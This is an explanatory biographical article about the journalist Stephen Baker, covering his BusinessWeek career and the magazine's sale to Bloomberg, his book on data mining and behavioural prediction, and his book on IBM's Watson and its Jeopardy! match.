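# Stephen Baker: BusinessWeek journalist and author on data and artificial intelligence

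## Who is Stephen Baker, and how did his career at BusinessWeek begin and end?

Stephen L. Baker is an American journalist and author who writes about data, computing and artificial intelligence for general readers. He spent almost 23 years at BusinessWeek, which the publisher McGraw-Hill owned until the financial-data company Bloomberg bought it in late 2009 and renamed it Bloomberg Businessweek. He is best known for two books. *The Numerati* (2008) describes the mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists who model people from their data. *Final Jeopardy* (2011) follows the IBM team behind Watson, the computer system that beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. He has since written novels and co-written a book on American health care.

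Baker came to data and AI as an outsider. He studied Spanish and history at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and journalism at Columbia, and according to his author page, HuffPost's *Stephen Baker*, he has always considered himself a foreign correspondent. Mathematics and computer science were foreign to him, and he called his reporting on them an "anthropological mission". In an interview with a public-relations site, Bad Pitch Blog's *Fast Five Q&A With BusinessWeek Senior Writer Stephen Baker* (2008), he said he was proudest of writing a book about mathematical modelling and data mining, a subject he had known nothing about. Data mining means searching large collections of records for patterns that help to classify people or predict what they will do. Readers new to the subject can follow his account, and both books are now old enough to check against what happened.

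### From Vermont to New York

His first newspaper was a weekly, the Black River Tribune in Ludlow, Vermont. He then covered oil in Venezuela, worked in Ecuador, and spent a year at the El Paso Herald-Post in Texas, on the Mexican border. BusinessWeek hired him in 1987 to open a bureau in Mexico City, according to *Layoffs begin at BusinessWeek* (2009) on the trade site Talking Biz News.

Baker's main reporting prize was for "Detroit South", a BusinessWeek story on the Mexican car industry. It won the Morton Frank Award for the best magazine business reporting from abroad, given by the Overseas Press Club, an association of American foreign correspondents. The citation, in the club's *The Morton Frank Award 1992*, praised the story for signalling the part Mexico would play in North American manufacturing over the next decade, and for its lessons about the North American Free Trade Agreement.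 The club named Baker with Elizabeth Weiner, David Woodruff "and team", though biographical notes usually credit him alone. A year later, he, Weiner and Geri Smith received a citation for excellence in the same category for "The Mexican Worker", according to the club's *The Morton Frank Award 1993*.

From Mexico he moved to Pittsburgh and covered heavy industry for six years. In 1998 the magazine sent him to Paris to report on European technology. In a farewell post that Talking Biz News quoted in *BusinessWeek staffers say goodbye* (2009), he wrote that at the time he knew far more about blast furnaces than semiconductors. After four years in Paris, he came to New York as acting technology editor, though he had never worked as an editor or covered technology in the United States. He later became a senior writer, still covering technology, and held that title until he left the magazine.

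The short biographies that accompany his books and talks do not all fit this sequence. Seoul Speakers, a speakers' bureau, plausibly lists him as a senior writer from 2003 to 2009, but it dates "Math Will Rock Your World", the cover story that led to *The Numerati*, to 2008 instead of January 2006. Learning Guild's *Stephen Baker* describes him as BusinessWeek's senior technology writer "for a decade", first in Paris and then in New York. He did cover technology for about a decade, but he did not hold that title throughout, since he was a correspondent in Paris and an acting editor when he first came to New York.

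### "Blogs Will Change Your Business"

Baker and his colleague Heather Green wrote BusinessWeek's cover story of 2 May 2005, "Blogs Will Change Your Business". They called blogs the most explosive outbreak in the world of information since the internet itself, O'Malley (2005) reported in *Business Week Enters Blogosphere*. They argued that information now got out whether a company wanted it to or not. They thought General Motors had handled this well by taking its quarrel with the Los Angeles Times to a blog, and that Google had handled it badly by firing a young programmer who had complained about the company on his own blog. Other bloggers turned on Google after the firing.

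In the first entry, Baker and Green dwelt on the self-obsession, hatred and bad writing found in blogs. The Columbia Journalism Review greeted the story with some mockery but credited the magazine with recognising that most Americans had never visited a blog. It also noted the story's forecast that established media companies would master blogs as an advertising tool and take over large commercial parts of the blogging world.

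Baker had the idea of writing the piece as a series of blog entries, which caused some trouble. In an entry on Blogspotting, the blog that BusinessWeek launched alongside the cover story and that he wrote with Green, he said editors kept sending paragraphs back as too "BusinessWeeky". He added that the two had to meet all the usual constraints of a magazine while also making the piece "bloggy". Writers Write's *Blogspotting Trying Not to Be Too BusinessWeeky* (2005) reproduced the entry.

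Three years later, they spent a month revising the article, interviewed some of the original sources again and asked Blogspotting's readers for suggestions, according to the blogger Debbie Weil. The new title, "Social Media Will Change Your Business", partly corrected the original's focus on blogs, which had aged less well than its advice to companies. Another blogger, Matt Rhodes, noted that the 2008 follow-up acknowledged a development the original had missed, and that only a quarter of Americans were reading a blog even once a month.

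Blogspotting's scope widened over time. By January 2009 its stated subject was how new technologies were changing business and society, with "data crunching or data targeting" listed beside blogs and wikis. According to Penguin's biography, *Stephen Baker*, The New York Times put it among 50 blogs to watch. Baker used it partly to try out ideas. He asked readers to nominate an innovator in social media for a profile, then answered their complaints about the method. When he added a live feed of Twitter messages to VoxStimuli, the magazine's blog about President Obama's economic stimulus plan, he admitted that an idea he had posted before commuting into New York was still at the top when he arrived.

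He could see what the same technology was doing to his employer. In the 2008 interview, he told Bad Pitch Blog that he saw no clear business model for in-depth reporting and editing, and that a young journalist should get off the editing track. In *Media crisis*, a January Blogspotting entry, Baker (2009) wrote that if the advertisers all came back tomorrow, he would feel immense relief and then disappointment, as if an interesting film had stopped halfway.

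### The sale and the layoffs

McGraw-Hill put BusinessWeek up for sale in the summer of 2009. The magazine was heading for a loss of more than $40 million that year on revenue of about $130 million. It had been worth about $1 billion at its peak in 2000, and Chittum (2009), in *BizWeek Emblematic of the Fall of Print*, attributed most of the collapse to advertisers, who had left much faster than readers had.

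Baker discussed all this publicly while he still worked at the magazine. On 16 July he wrote that he had spent most of the week on the "final 5 percent" of an article, the polishing just before it goes to print. In a post that Talking Biz News quoted in *A BusinessWeek staffer offers his advice on fixing the magazine* (2009), he suggested using communities and algorithms to save money and serve readers better. If the magazine put stories online before this polishing, readers could tell the writers what else they wanted to know, and the writers could use those responses in the printed version. The algorithms, which he left for a later post, would tailor the website's news to each reader.

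Three days later he wrote about the foreign bureaus. When BusinessWeek sent him to Mexico City, he had expected modest pay and a desk in his own apartment, but the magazine gave him a formal bureau and more salary than he had asked for. Paris was grander still, with an office near the Arc de Triomphe and a generous rent subsidy. He now thought this spending had helped maintain the image that let a magazine charge many thousands of dollars for a page of advertising, and that his modest expectations had been right after all. He wrote that the trade had been riding a "Madison Ave bubble", in a passage Talking Biz News carried in *The changes in working conditions* (2009). He expected future correspondents to be young and poorly paid, which he did not think was entirely bad, since they would be quicker to move to the action and take chances.

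By August, Baker wanted BusinessWeek to leave McGraw-Hill. In a post excerpted in Talking Biz News' *Why BW must leave McGraw-Hill* (2009), he argued that the company was slow, bureaucratic and short of ideas at the top. A patient owner that loved the brand and absorbed the losses had seemed a luxury, but he thought that patience had also relieved the magazine of the pressure to remake itself. He preferred to take his chances with a faster company.

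McGraw-Hill (2009) announced on 13 October that it had agreed to sell BusinessWeek to Bloomberg. It did not disclose the terms, but BusinessWeek's website reported a price of between $2 million and $5 million in cash, plus liabilities. Bloomberg made its money from the terminal, a data service that traders and bankers rented for about $20,000 a year. Norman Pearlstine, Bloomberg's chief content officer, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Bloomberg buys BusinessWeek* (2009) that the magazine's articles would make the terminal more valuable to subscribers, and that the magazine's name would help Bloomberg reach a wider public and sell more terminals.

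Baker did not believe it. In a post of 16 October, which Talking Biz News quoted in *BW staffer unconvinced as to how deal will help Bloomberg* (2009), he wrote that the terminal ran on proprietary technology while the world was moving to open standards, and that people needed training courses to use it. Traders put up with this because they lose money if a competitor gets the data first. Executives in other businesses have no such reason, so he doubted that a magazine could open up much of a new market. He thought that to reach them, Bloomberg would have to sell premium data on the web for a fraction of the terminal's price.

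Baker was laid off on 19 November. He took the elevator to the 46th floor of the McGraw-Hill building to receive his termination, and wrote on his blog that day that Bloomberg had not offered him a job. He added that this was no great surprise, because he had made his mixed feelings about the deal clear. Biographical notes tend to call him a former BusinessWeek writer without mentioning the layoff. Heather Green, his co-author on Blogspotting, lost her job in the same round.

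The number of other staff who left is less certain. Domain-b's *Bloomberg to sack a third of BusinessWeek staff* (2009) relayed press reports of up to 130 job cuts, about half of them among an editorial staff of 200, but a Bloomberg spokeswoman called the total inaccurate. Within a week, Talking Biz News's *BW staffers remaining were "ineligible or not selected." Ugh* (2009) put the number at 123 and described them all as editorial staff, which would be well over half the newsroom. But the same site's *BW international staff fares better than domestic reporters, editors* (2009) had estimated a few days earlier that 30 to 40 percent of the American editorial staff had left, so 123 probably counts departures from every department.

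McGraw-Hill completed the sale on 1 December, the day Baker had given as his last. Talking Biz News that day quoted his farewell, in which he wrote that his career at the magazine "wraps up tomorrow", so he either wrote it the evening before or stayed a day longer than planned. He described the job as an education in which he would start out ignorant and learn from sources and colleagues, and said he meant to keep in touch with those colleagues online.

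### Did the terminal hold the magazine back?

After leaving BusinessWeek, Baker returned to the subject in a post of 18 February 2010, quoted in Talking Biz News' *Why a new owner won't help BusinessWeek* (2010). He argued that Bloomberg's news service was not a business model for journalism because it was bundled with the terminal, much as Microsoft bundled Internet Explorer with its very profitable operating system. He bet that subscribers would never pay enough for the news alone to support more than 2,000 reporters. He also argued that a company that depends on one product cannot tolerate a threat to it, and that the terminal's appeal rested on speed and authority, which conflicted with blogs and stories built from readers' contributions. He concluded that Bloomberg Businessweek was "shackled" when print most needed to experiment, and reported that its social-media ventures and website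 had already withered.

Events in the first year supported his view. A former colleague, Weiss (2010), in *R.I.P. BusinessWeek's Independent Identity*, counted three writers in New York, down from about 35 in 2004, though many of the others had moved to Bloomberg's wire service. In November 2010 the company cut the magazine's online staff again. Talking Biz News, in *Layoffs at Bloomberg Businessweek's online operations* (2010), quoted a spokeswoman who called the cut a "small reduction".

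He was also right about the money. In *The trouble at Bloomberg*, an investigation for the rival magazine Fortune, Elkind (2013) found that the terminal brought in 85 percent of the company's revenue and virtually all its profit. Terminal sales had also flattened. Baker had written of 300,000 subscriptions in 2009, and four years later there were 318,000. The company had spent more than $2 billion on other businesses, with little result.

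Baker left out that the terminal's profits could also pay for experiments. The new editor, Josh Tyrangiel, made Bloomberg Businessweek opinionated, edgy and much admired, and Michael Bloomberg spent many millions on the revival while print advertising collapsed, according to Poynter (2016), whose writer had been a columnist at the magazine under Tyrangiel. The company also built up its websites. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Rise of Bloomberg Online* (2012) described it as odd that a firm whose profits depended on restricting access to information was giving so much away. None of this suggests that the magazine was constrained, at least in the first half of the decade.

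The conflict he had predicted came later, in a different form. Fortune (2015) quoted a Politico account of divisions between the terminal's data-driven news and Tyrangiel's operation. By the end of 2016, Tyrangiel had left, the company had dismissed his successor, and Poynter's sources said the founder was tired of losing money. Poynter expected the planned relaunch to mark the end of the magazine.

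Bloomberg cut the print edition of Businessweek to a monthly in 2024 and kept publishing daily online. According to a staff memo in *Bloomberg launching weekend product, cutting BusinessWeek to monthly* (Roush, 2023), Businessweek had more unique visitors than any other section of the website. Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Businessweek Relaunches with Debut Monthly Print Edition, Enhanced Digital Experience* (2024) credited it with a key role in turning readers into subscribers, of whom the company then had about 590,000. These figures come from the magazine's owner and do not include its profit or loss. The magazine did not regain the separate staff whose loss Weiss had complained about. Its editor, Brad Stone, said in Nieman Lab's *Bloomberg Businessweek's editor believes print remains the ultimate "distraction-free news product"* (2024) that he had only a few dedicated writers and drew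 mostly on Bloomberg's newsroom of 2,900. A digital subscription cost $299 a year. This was fairly close to what Baker had recommended in October 2009, a web product at a fraction of the terminal's price, but he had expected Bloomberg to sell data rather than journalism.

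## What did Baker argue about data and the prediction of human behaviour?

Baker argued that people leave behind so much data that mathematicians can model them individually, and that companies and governments will use these models to predict and change people's behaviour. He first made the argument in *Math Will Rock Your World*, BusinessWeek's cover story of 23 January 2006, and extended it in *The Numerati* two years later.

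### "Math Will Rock Your World"

The cover story opens with Inform Technologies, a start-up whose software read thousands of press articles and blog posts a day, grouped the related ones and sent each user a personal selection. To explain how words become mathematics, Baker asked readers to imagine an object, which he called a polytope, with an edge for every known piece of information. Each article is a line inside it. An article on Bordeaux wine lies near France, agriculture, wine and alcoholism, and the software works out how relevant two articles are to each other by measuring the angle between their lines.

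For example, articles might be scored on just three topics (wine, France and football). An article on Bordeaux scores 3, 2 and 0, one on a French grape harvest scores 2, 1 and 0, and one on a French football match scores 0, 2 and 3. The cosine of the angle between two articles is the sum of the products of their scores on each topic, divided by the product of the two lines' lengths. This gives about 0.99 for Bordeaux and the harvest, an angle of 7 degrees, and about 0.31 for Bordeaux and the football match, an angle of 72 degrees. A reader of the Bordeaux article therefore gets the harvest article rather than the football one.

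Baker reasoned that if mathematics could do this to a long article, it could do the same to businesses and people. He expected that over the next decade companies and governments would model everyone as workers, shoppers, voters and patients. The models of 2006 were "stick figures". He thought many later ones would be eerily accurate and others laughably wrong, but that their owners would use them anyway. Some businesses had already started. The casino company Harrah's kept profiles of millions of gamblers and used them to decide which ones to tempt with dinners and weekends away. Umbria, a Colorado firm that scanned blogs for market research, found that young men were mixing Gatorade with alcohol in the hope of a milder hangover.

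Baker also warned that this modelling would keep eroding privacy. Shops would be able to track intimate purchases, and employers could rank people by the minutes they wasted. People might come to feel that a credit rating or a genome had settled their future. Patients who feared exposure would withhold the records that medical researchers needed. Baker described one remedy from Cynthia Dwork, a cryptographer at Microsoft, who was adding numerical "noise" to records so that researchers could study a group without identifying anyone in it. She admitted to him that gifted hackers could still find ways in. Her approach later became known as differential privacy.

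### How IBM set out to model its own staff

The book grew out of one interview for that article. In *We're All Just A Number* (2008), an interview published by INFORMS, the American society for operations research (the mathematics of using resources efficiently), Baker recalled first meeting Samer Takriti. Takriti, a Syrian-born mathematician who had worked at Enron, was leading an effort at IBM to model its consultants. Baker thought that if Takriti could do this with IBM's employees, other mathematicians could do it with any group of people.

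IBM had done something similar with goods. After the Second World War, its researchers built a mathematical model of the company's supply chain, including raw materials, trucking schedules and factories, and calculated how to run it faster and more cheaply. IBM later sold that skill to other companies. By the 2000s it was selling more expertise than machinery, so its main resource was its staff. A team of 40 began to model 50,000 of its consultants.

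They started with company records, which sorted the consultants into 200 categories. Takriti wanted more detail. E-mail could show who dealt with whom, on the theory that people who write to each other a lot are likely to work well together. Calendars could show who was free, and mobile devices would eventually show where everyone was. In *Managing, Literally, By The Numbers*, an extract from the book in BusinessWeek, Baker (2008) described the aim as automating much of what people now call management. He also imagined models that might one day include a worker's commute, allies and enemies, and even whether a bee sting or a peanut sauce could be dangerous.

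From this the program would calculate how well each person fitted a given job. A manager who needed a team for a new call centre in Manila would fill in a form, much like one for booking a holiday, and the program would search the worldwide database and propose a team. In Baker's example, one candidate is only a 69 percent fit but could do the work after two weeks of training, so the manager has to decide whether the job can wait. IBM could also run its workers' skills through the kind of software it used for financial projections, according to a passage quoted on a data-mining blog, Datalligence's *The Numerati* (2008). Managers could test changes on the models before making them, for example by estimating what a $600 spreadsheet course would do for someone's output, or how colleagues would cope if the company moved their jobs to Bangalore.

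Most of this was still a plan. Takriti told Baker that it would take years, partly because people, unlike machines, learn to game a system, for example by setting low sales targets or by deleting a rival's report and claiming it was an accident. He hoped that bosses would discover strengths that workers did not know they had, but he admitted that the project made him nervous. Baker predicted that IBM would sell the method to other employers if it raised productivity, but he had no results to report.

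### Shoppers, voters, bloggers, patients and lovers

In *The Numerati*, Baker (2008) devoted a chapter each to people as workers, shoppers, voters, bloggers, terrorists, patients and lovers. In a passage quoted by CBS News, he wrote that Yahoo alone collected 110 billion pieces of data about its customers in a month, but that turning them into clear portraits was "a slog".

The shopper's data come from loyalty cards and "smart carts", supermarket trolleys with computers. The mathematician John Allen Paulos, who reviewed the book for the Philadelphia Inquirer, thought this one of its best examples. Paulos (2008) explained in *A brave new world of snoopy software* that steady spending suggests a budget, low-fat food suggests a diet, and high-fat ice cream suggests that the diet has failed. The cart can remind shoppers what they have forgotten, and the shop can rearrange its shelves to sell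 more of its most profitable goods. In the voter chapter, analysts use similar clues to guess how people vote and whom to ask for money. Companies were interested in bloggers because bloggers gave honest opinions of products for free. Software estimated a blogger's age and sex from the writing, and companies used the results to track tastes and target advertisements.

The patient chapter is about sensors. Researchers hoped that a floor could measure an old person's gait and warn of an impending stroke, or that a telephone could register a slight delay in recognising a relative's voice. Thiele (2011), an operations researcher, picked out Baker's story of a failure, in which a woman's sensors showed that she had gained eight pounds overnight. The sensors had correctly measured the extra weight, which could have meant a dangerous build-up of fluid, but it came from her small dog, which had jumped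 onto the bed.

In the lover chapter Baker moved from online dating to job applications, since in both a person must first be selected by a computer. He cited a figure that 94 percent of American corporations asked for electronic résumés, which software sifted before a manager saw any. He concluded that if we want to be found, we "must fit ourselves to algorithms".

### Can data mining find terrorists?

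In 2006 Baker had suggested that pattern-finding software might one day point the police towards people planning attacks. In the book he included an opposing view from Jeff Jonas, another IBM scientist. Jonas did not object to searching personal data as such. According to PBS, he had made his name in Las Vegas with a program that found hidden links between people, such as an address shared by a casino job applicant and a known card cheat.

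He objected to looking for suspects by statistical pattern. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) pointed out that marketers learn from millions of purchases and banks from thousands of frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happen once or twice every few years, and each is different, so a program has almost nothing to learn from. Searching for unusual behaviour instead would flag innocent eccentrics, and terrorists could avoid detection by acting normally.

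They also pointed to the problem of false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 1,000 plotters live among 300 million people, and that a test is right 99 percent of the time for plotters and innocent people alike. It would correctly flag 990 plotters, but it would also flag 2,999,990 innocent people, or 1 percent of the other 299,999,000. Only about one in 3,030 flagged people would be a plotter. For at least half the alarms to be correct, the test could wrongly flag no more than about three innocent people in a million.

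A shop can tolerate errors on this scale because a wasted leaflet costs about a dollar. When the police make such an error, they investigate an innocent person and have less time for real leads. Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start with known suspects and trace their connections. Two of the September 11 hijackers were already suspects, and one was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. Other hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and a credit card.

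Taipale (2007), in testimony to the US Senate, replied that this division between following suspects and searching for patterns was largely false, and that the paper had defined data mining too narrowly. He had a point, since an agency can combine methods. In the example above, a second, independent test of the same accuracy would leave 980 plotters and about 30,000 innocent people. The shortage of past cases is a more serious problem than the false alarms, because nobody can know that a test is 99 percent accurate without enough past plotters to try it on. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, also concluded that it is impossible to validate a model of rare events that have not happened, according to the Cato Institute's *Report to DoD Data Mining Won't Catch Terrorism*.

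Within weeks of the book's publication, a committee of the US National Research Council, which included Dwork, supported Jonas's position. It found that identifying terrorists automatically was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, as reported in The Noisy Channel's *NRC Report Data Mining Won't Find the Terrorists* (2008). The blog's author thought the committee must have known that every method produces false alarms, and that the real question was whether data mining worked better than the alternatives.

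Baker seems to have treated Jonas fairly. Jim Harper, Jonas's co-author, wrote in Technology Liberation Front's *An Interesting Interview and Some Economic Nonsense* (2008) that Baker had described the dissent "pretty accurately" in a radio interview, and that Jonas approved of how the book treated him. Harper was not just being polite, since he was scathing about other things Baker said.

### What Baker welcomed, feared and advised

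Baker wrote that mathematicians wanted to alter human behaviour, but he was more hopeful than *Our Digital Lives, Monitored By A Hidden 'Numerati'* (2008) suggested. That summary of his interview with the public-radio programme Fresh Air presented him as warning that mathematicians were poised to control human behaviour. He told INFORMS that customised service was better than being treated as "some kind of herd animal", as people were in the 1950s and 1960s. A doctor who knows which medicines work for a patient can do more good. He added that the data was being searched by machines, not by people laughing at private conversations.

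Baker's main argument about privacy was that people give it up willingly. They carry mobile phones and use supermarket discount cards because these are convenient or save money. The argument holds reasonably well for discount cards, but not for IBM's consultants, who could hardly refuse to use the company's e-mail. Baker weakened it further in his introduction to the book, where he wrote that models of people would work as "lab rats" without those people's knowledge.

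Baker saw health insurance as a subsidy from the healthy to the sick, and he worried that better predictions would let insurers pick out the people likely to cost them money. Harper replied that insurance is protection against risk, so nobody can insure against an illness that is certain to occur, and paying for it is just a subsidy. That is right about certainties, but most medical predictions only change the odds. Where an insurer charges everyone the same, people at low risk do subsidise people at high risk, and better predictions give the insurer a reason to stop charging a single price.

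The financial crisis broke as the book came out, and Baker had blamed it in the introduction on faulty models of property loans. He told INFORMS that he did not know about the mathematics, but that much of the data had been extremely faulty. He did not think finance could go back to personal judgement, because automated lending handled so much more business, so he saw the choice as "good math or bad math". If Jonas is right, there may also be questions with too little data for any mathematics to help.

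Baker's advice was about living with the models, and none of it would stop an employer from building one. He advised readers to learn statistics and probability, even if they were headed for the humanities as he had been. In the cover story he had told managers to learn enough to question the assumptions behind a number. He also suggested that workers list their achievements in spreadsheets, so that a computer could recognise their worth.

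### Did he make the mathematics look like magic?

Some reviewers liked the lack of technical detail. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *The Numerati* (2008), praised the book as slim and free of mystifying equations. Paulos noted that it "contains no mathematics", though Baker hinted at ideas from statistics and network theory. Thiele thought the level was excellent for a general reader but was sometimes frustrated because she wanted to know what made the experts' problems hard.

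A harsher complaint was that Baker made fairly simple methods seem like magic. Readers could follow the scores and angles behind the polytope, for example, but are left with an object of "near-infinite dimensions". BusinessWeek introduced its extract as a meeting with "mathematical wizards". PopMatters' *The Numerati, by Stephen Baker* objected to his claim that only "crack mathematicians" could make sense of people's data, because it implied that people could not understand themselves without such experts.

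In a March 2009 interview with the software company SAS, Baker told LeVoyer that he might reconsider the title of *The Numerati* because it suggested more mathematics than he had intended (*Interview with Stephen Baker, author of The Numerati*). He said he could not do the calculations but found the logic easy to follow. He thought the Numerati reasoned much like anyone who is asked for a $100 loan and weighs up the chance of getting it back. This comparison explains the subject better than the talk of wizards does, and it would have improved the book.

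PopMatters also called Baker "fawning" towards the companies he visited and accused him of presenting management's wishes as everyone's fate. He did tend to talk this way, telling INFORMS that a big company or a government had to automate and that the return to automated lending after the crisis was "inevitable". Kirkus Reviews thought *The Numerati* had come about five years too late to shock anybody, but found it well considered.

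### How the predictions have held up

JerryFish wrote in *Book review*, on the blog of the statistics program JMP, that several of Baker's forecasts had come true by early 2020. People wore devices that monitored their health, companies tailored advertisements to what people bought, and political campaigns used browsing habits to decide whom to ask for money. Baker had also expected shops to recognise customers by their faces and change the displays to suit them, but they did not yet do so. He had described researchers putting sensors in the homes of the old and sick, whereas the reviewer's examples of health monitoring were Apple watches and bathroom scales, which healthy people buy for themselves.

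These successes mostly involve collecting data and targeting messages. They do not show that the models predict individuals well, which was the larger claim. The book's jacket promised predictions of "stunning accuracy", and Baker wrote that the ultimate goal was to build models as complex as the people themselves. When he started, the most heavily funded models were far simpler than that. Jonas and Harper cited industry response rates from 2004 that ranged from 0.04 percent for television appeals to 5.78 percent for telephone calls, so even the best of these methods failed with more than nine people in ten. An advertiser can profit at that rate, but a manager who chose staff with the same accuracy would nearly always choose wrongly. The spread of targeted advertising is therefore poor evidence for the automated management that Baker foresaw at IBM.

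## What did Baker report and conclude about IBM's Watson?

Baker concluded that Watson was a great feat of engineering but understood none of its answers. He expected machines like it to take over work that consists of answering questions, and people to keep the lead in conversation and original ideas for decades. He made this case in *Final Jeopardy* (2011) and in the articles and interviews that accompanied it.

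*Jeopardy!* is hard for a computer because its clues are full of puns and allusions. After the host reads a clue, the first of three players to press a buzzer may respond, and the response must be phrased as a question. A right response adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players must judge which answers are worth the risk. Each game has three Daily Doubles, clues on which only the player who picked them may bet and respond. Everyone bets on the last clue, Final Jeopardy. IBM wanted a successor to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, but most of its researchers thought it was impossible to build one that could play the quiz show well. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalled that he was the only one willing to take it on.

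### A year inside the project

Baker spent a year following David Ferrucci's team. The publisher sold the e-book without its last chapter about a month before the broadcasts, and buyers would receive that chapter as a free update after the final episode aired, according to the blurb on AbeBooks. The printed book came out on 17 February 2011, the day after that episode. IBM and the show had already taped the match on 14 January.

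Baker's access gave him stories that IBM had little reason to advertise. In early 2007 Ferrucci feared that the task might be too easy, and that a hobbyist with free software would do it first. *Could Watson Have Been Defeated by Homebrew?*, an extract from the book, describes how he gave a new recruit, James Fan, 500 clues and one month to build a rival system alone. Fan began by typing clues into Google and looking for a Wikipedia page whose subject was the answer. A joke about a Czech story writer and Max Brod led straight to Franz Kafka, but the method worked only once or twice in ten tries. This is good evidence against the claim, made by a sceptic in The New Atlantis, that search engines already did most of what Watson needed.

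Fan's finished system did almost as well as Piquant, IBM's existing question-answering program, but both were far too weak. Baker wrote that Piquant got 30 percent of the clues right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the team's paper, gives its accuracy as 13 percent on *Jeopardy!* clues and about 33 percent on simpler questions from a research competition, so Baker probably confused the two tests.

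The last chapter describes a disagreement over an on-screen panel showing Watson's top answers and its confidence in each. Alex Trebek, the show's host, worried that the panel would distract viewers. Ferrucci feared that without it people would assume someone had fed Watson the answers. In the extract published by Readers Entertainment, Ferrucci has the panel taken down while Trebek is at lunch, and after one game Trebek asks for it back.

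Baker gave up some independence for this access. He relied on IBM for most of what he saw, and his publisher built the book's release around IBM's television event. *Book by Stephen Baker*, in Maclean's, called it "effectively a tie-in book". When a Wall Street Journal reader suspected that IBM would never risk a match it might lose, Baker replied in *What's up with Watson?* that a certain winner would have made tedious television. But he wrote openly about the machine's failures and IBM's salesmanship. He described the team's alarm when Watson, given a clue about a famous French bacteriologist, answered with the title of a Brazilian comedy about cannibals. He also reported that Watson lost three practice games to Greg Lindsay, a journalist and former contestant. Lindsay had to keep quiet about the games for a year under a non-disclosure agreement, as Baker noted in *Jeopardy champ blogs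 his sparring win over IBM's Watson*.

### How Watson answered a clue

In *The programmer's dilemma*, an article adapted from the book, Baker followed one clue through an early version of the system. The clue was to name the northernmost of the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States.

Watson's programs first parsed the sentence and looked for the type of answer it called for. Here "the one" meant a country, which reduced the possibilities to 194. The team could not simply write a list for every type, because a sample of 20,000 clues contained 2,500 different types, and the 200 most common covered less than half the sample. Another program detected that this clue had one question inside another, so Watson had to find the four countries before it could compare them.

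Watson then generated candidate answers by searching a store of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, since it had no internet access during play. Many programs searched at once in different ways, and most of their results were useless, such as attempts to rhyme "north" with "diplomatic". The program for nested clues found Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, checked their coordinates and proposed North Korea. By 2010 Watson was generating several hundred candidates for each clue, and for about 85 percent of clues the right answer was among the top 250. Later steps could not recover an answer that the search had missed altogether.

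A quick filter then cut the list to about 100 candidates, and more than 50 programs scored the evidence for each. One method was to put the candidate into the clue and search for similar sentences, such as "North Korea has no diplomatic relations with the United States". Different programs caught different mistakes. For a clue about who received a presidential pardon on 8 September 1974, Watson might find a sentence stating that Ford pardoned Nixon on that date. A program that counts matching words would give Ford and Nixon almost the same score, but one that compares the grammar would identify Nixon as the recipient.

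Watson combined these results into a confidence score, its estimate of how likely an answer was to be right. It first merged different names for the same thing, such as Abraham Lincoln and Honest Abe. It then weighted each program's scores by how well it had done on old clues with known answers. For instance, a program that rearranges letters counted heavily on anagrams and very little on other clues.

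The confidence score mattered as much as the answers. Suppose two systems can each answer 40 clues in 100 correctly. A system that can identify those clues can attempt 50 and get 40 right, or 80 percent, while one that has to pick its 50 at random will get only about 20 right.

Watson's last step was to decide whether to buzz. On a $1,000 clue, a player with confidence *c* who answers gains 1,000*c* − 1,000(1 − *c*) dollars on average, which is positive only if *c* is above 0.5. But if the player stays silent, an opponent may answer and collect the money. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, calculated that early in a game an average human contestant should buzz at a confidence of about 0.43. If both opponents have already answered wrongly, the threshold rises to 0.5. Late in the game Watson calculated new thresholds from the scores,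 since a player who is certain to lose by staying silent may have to buzz on a weak guess.

An early version took two hours to do all this on a single processor. The team cut the time to between three and five seconds by dividing the work among some 2,500 processor cores.

Watson also had special programs for wordplay, such as "Before and After" categories, in which two answers overlap. In Cook's Scientific American interview, *Watson, the Computer Jeopardy! Champion, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Baker gave the example of a moonwalking singer who is also a southern city. Watson would respond "What is Michael Jackson Mississippi", combining Michael Jackson with Jackson, Mississippi. Baker doubted that this skill would be much use outside the studio. Puzzles made up only 2 to 3 percent of clues, but they usually filled a whole category of five, so a player who could not solve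 them might lose the game.

### "What is Toronto?????"

Watson's most famous mistake came in Final Jeopardy on the second evening. The category was US cities, and contestants had to identify the city whose largest airport was named for a Second World War hero and whose second largest was named for a battle of that war. The answer was Chicago, but Watson responded with Toronto and a string of question marks.

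Baker explained the mistake in an interview with Roell, in *The best books on Watson*. Watson had learned from old clues that categories are unreliable guides. For example, the answer to a clue in a category about American novelists may be the title of a novel. Watson therefore treated "US cities" as weak evidence and did not rule out Canada. It also probably failed to connect Chicago's Midway airport with the Battle of Midway. In an article quoted by Mind Matters (2019), Baker put Watson's confidence at 14 percent for Toronto and 11 percent for Chicago. Watson had bet only $947. It would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue with confidence that low, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

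The confidence score had therefore correctly marked the answer as poor, but it could not show that the answer was absurd. IBM had a "dumb team" to prevent such embarrassments, and had considered letting Watson respond "I don't know". Baker pointed out that people guess using common sense, which Watson "utterly lacks".

### The match and the buzzer

Watson won 47 of 73 practice games between October 2009 and March 2010 against people who had mostly appeared on the show once or twice. In autumn 2010 an improved version won 39 of 55 against finalists and semi-finalists from the show's Tournament of Champions. Lindsay, who had beaten the earlier version, explained in McKinsey's *Changing the game* that he looked for Daily Doubles and bet heavily on them. Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, bet the same way in a practice game the day before the match and beat Watson by about $50,000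 to $39,000.

Jennings could not repeat this on television. Watson was tied with the other champion, Brad Rutter, at $5,000 after the first evening and far ahead after the second. It finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600 (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*). As the IBM team had acknowledged in 2010, one or two games are too few to measure how well a system answers questions. The 55 games against champions are better evidence, and Watson did not win about three in ten.

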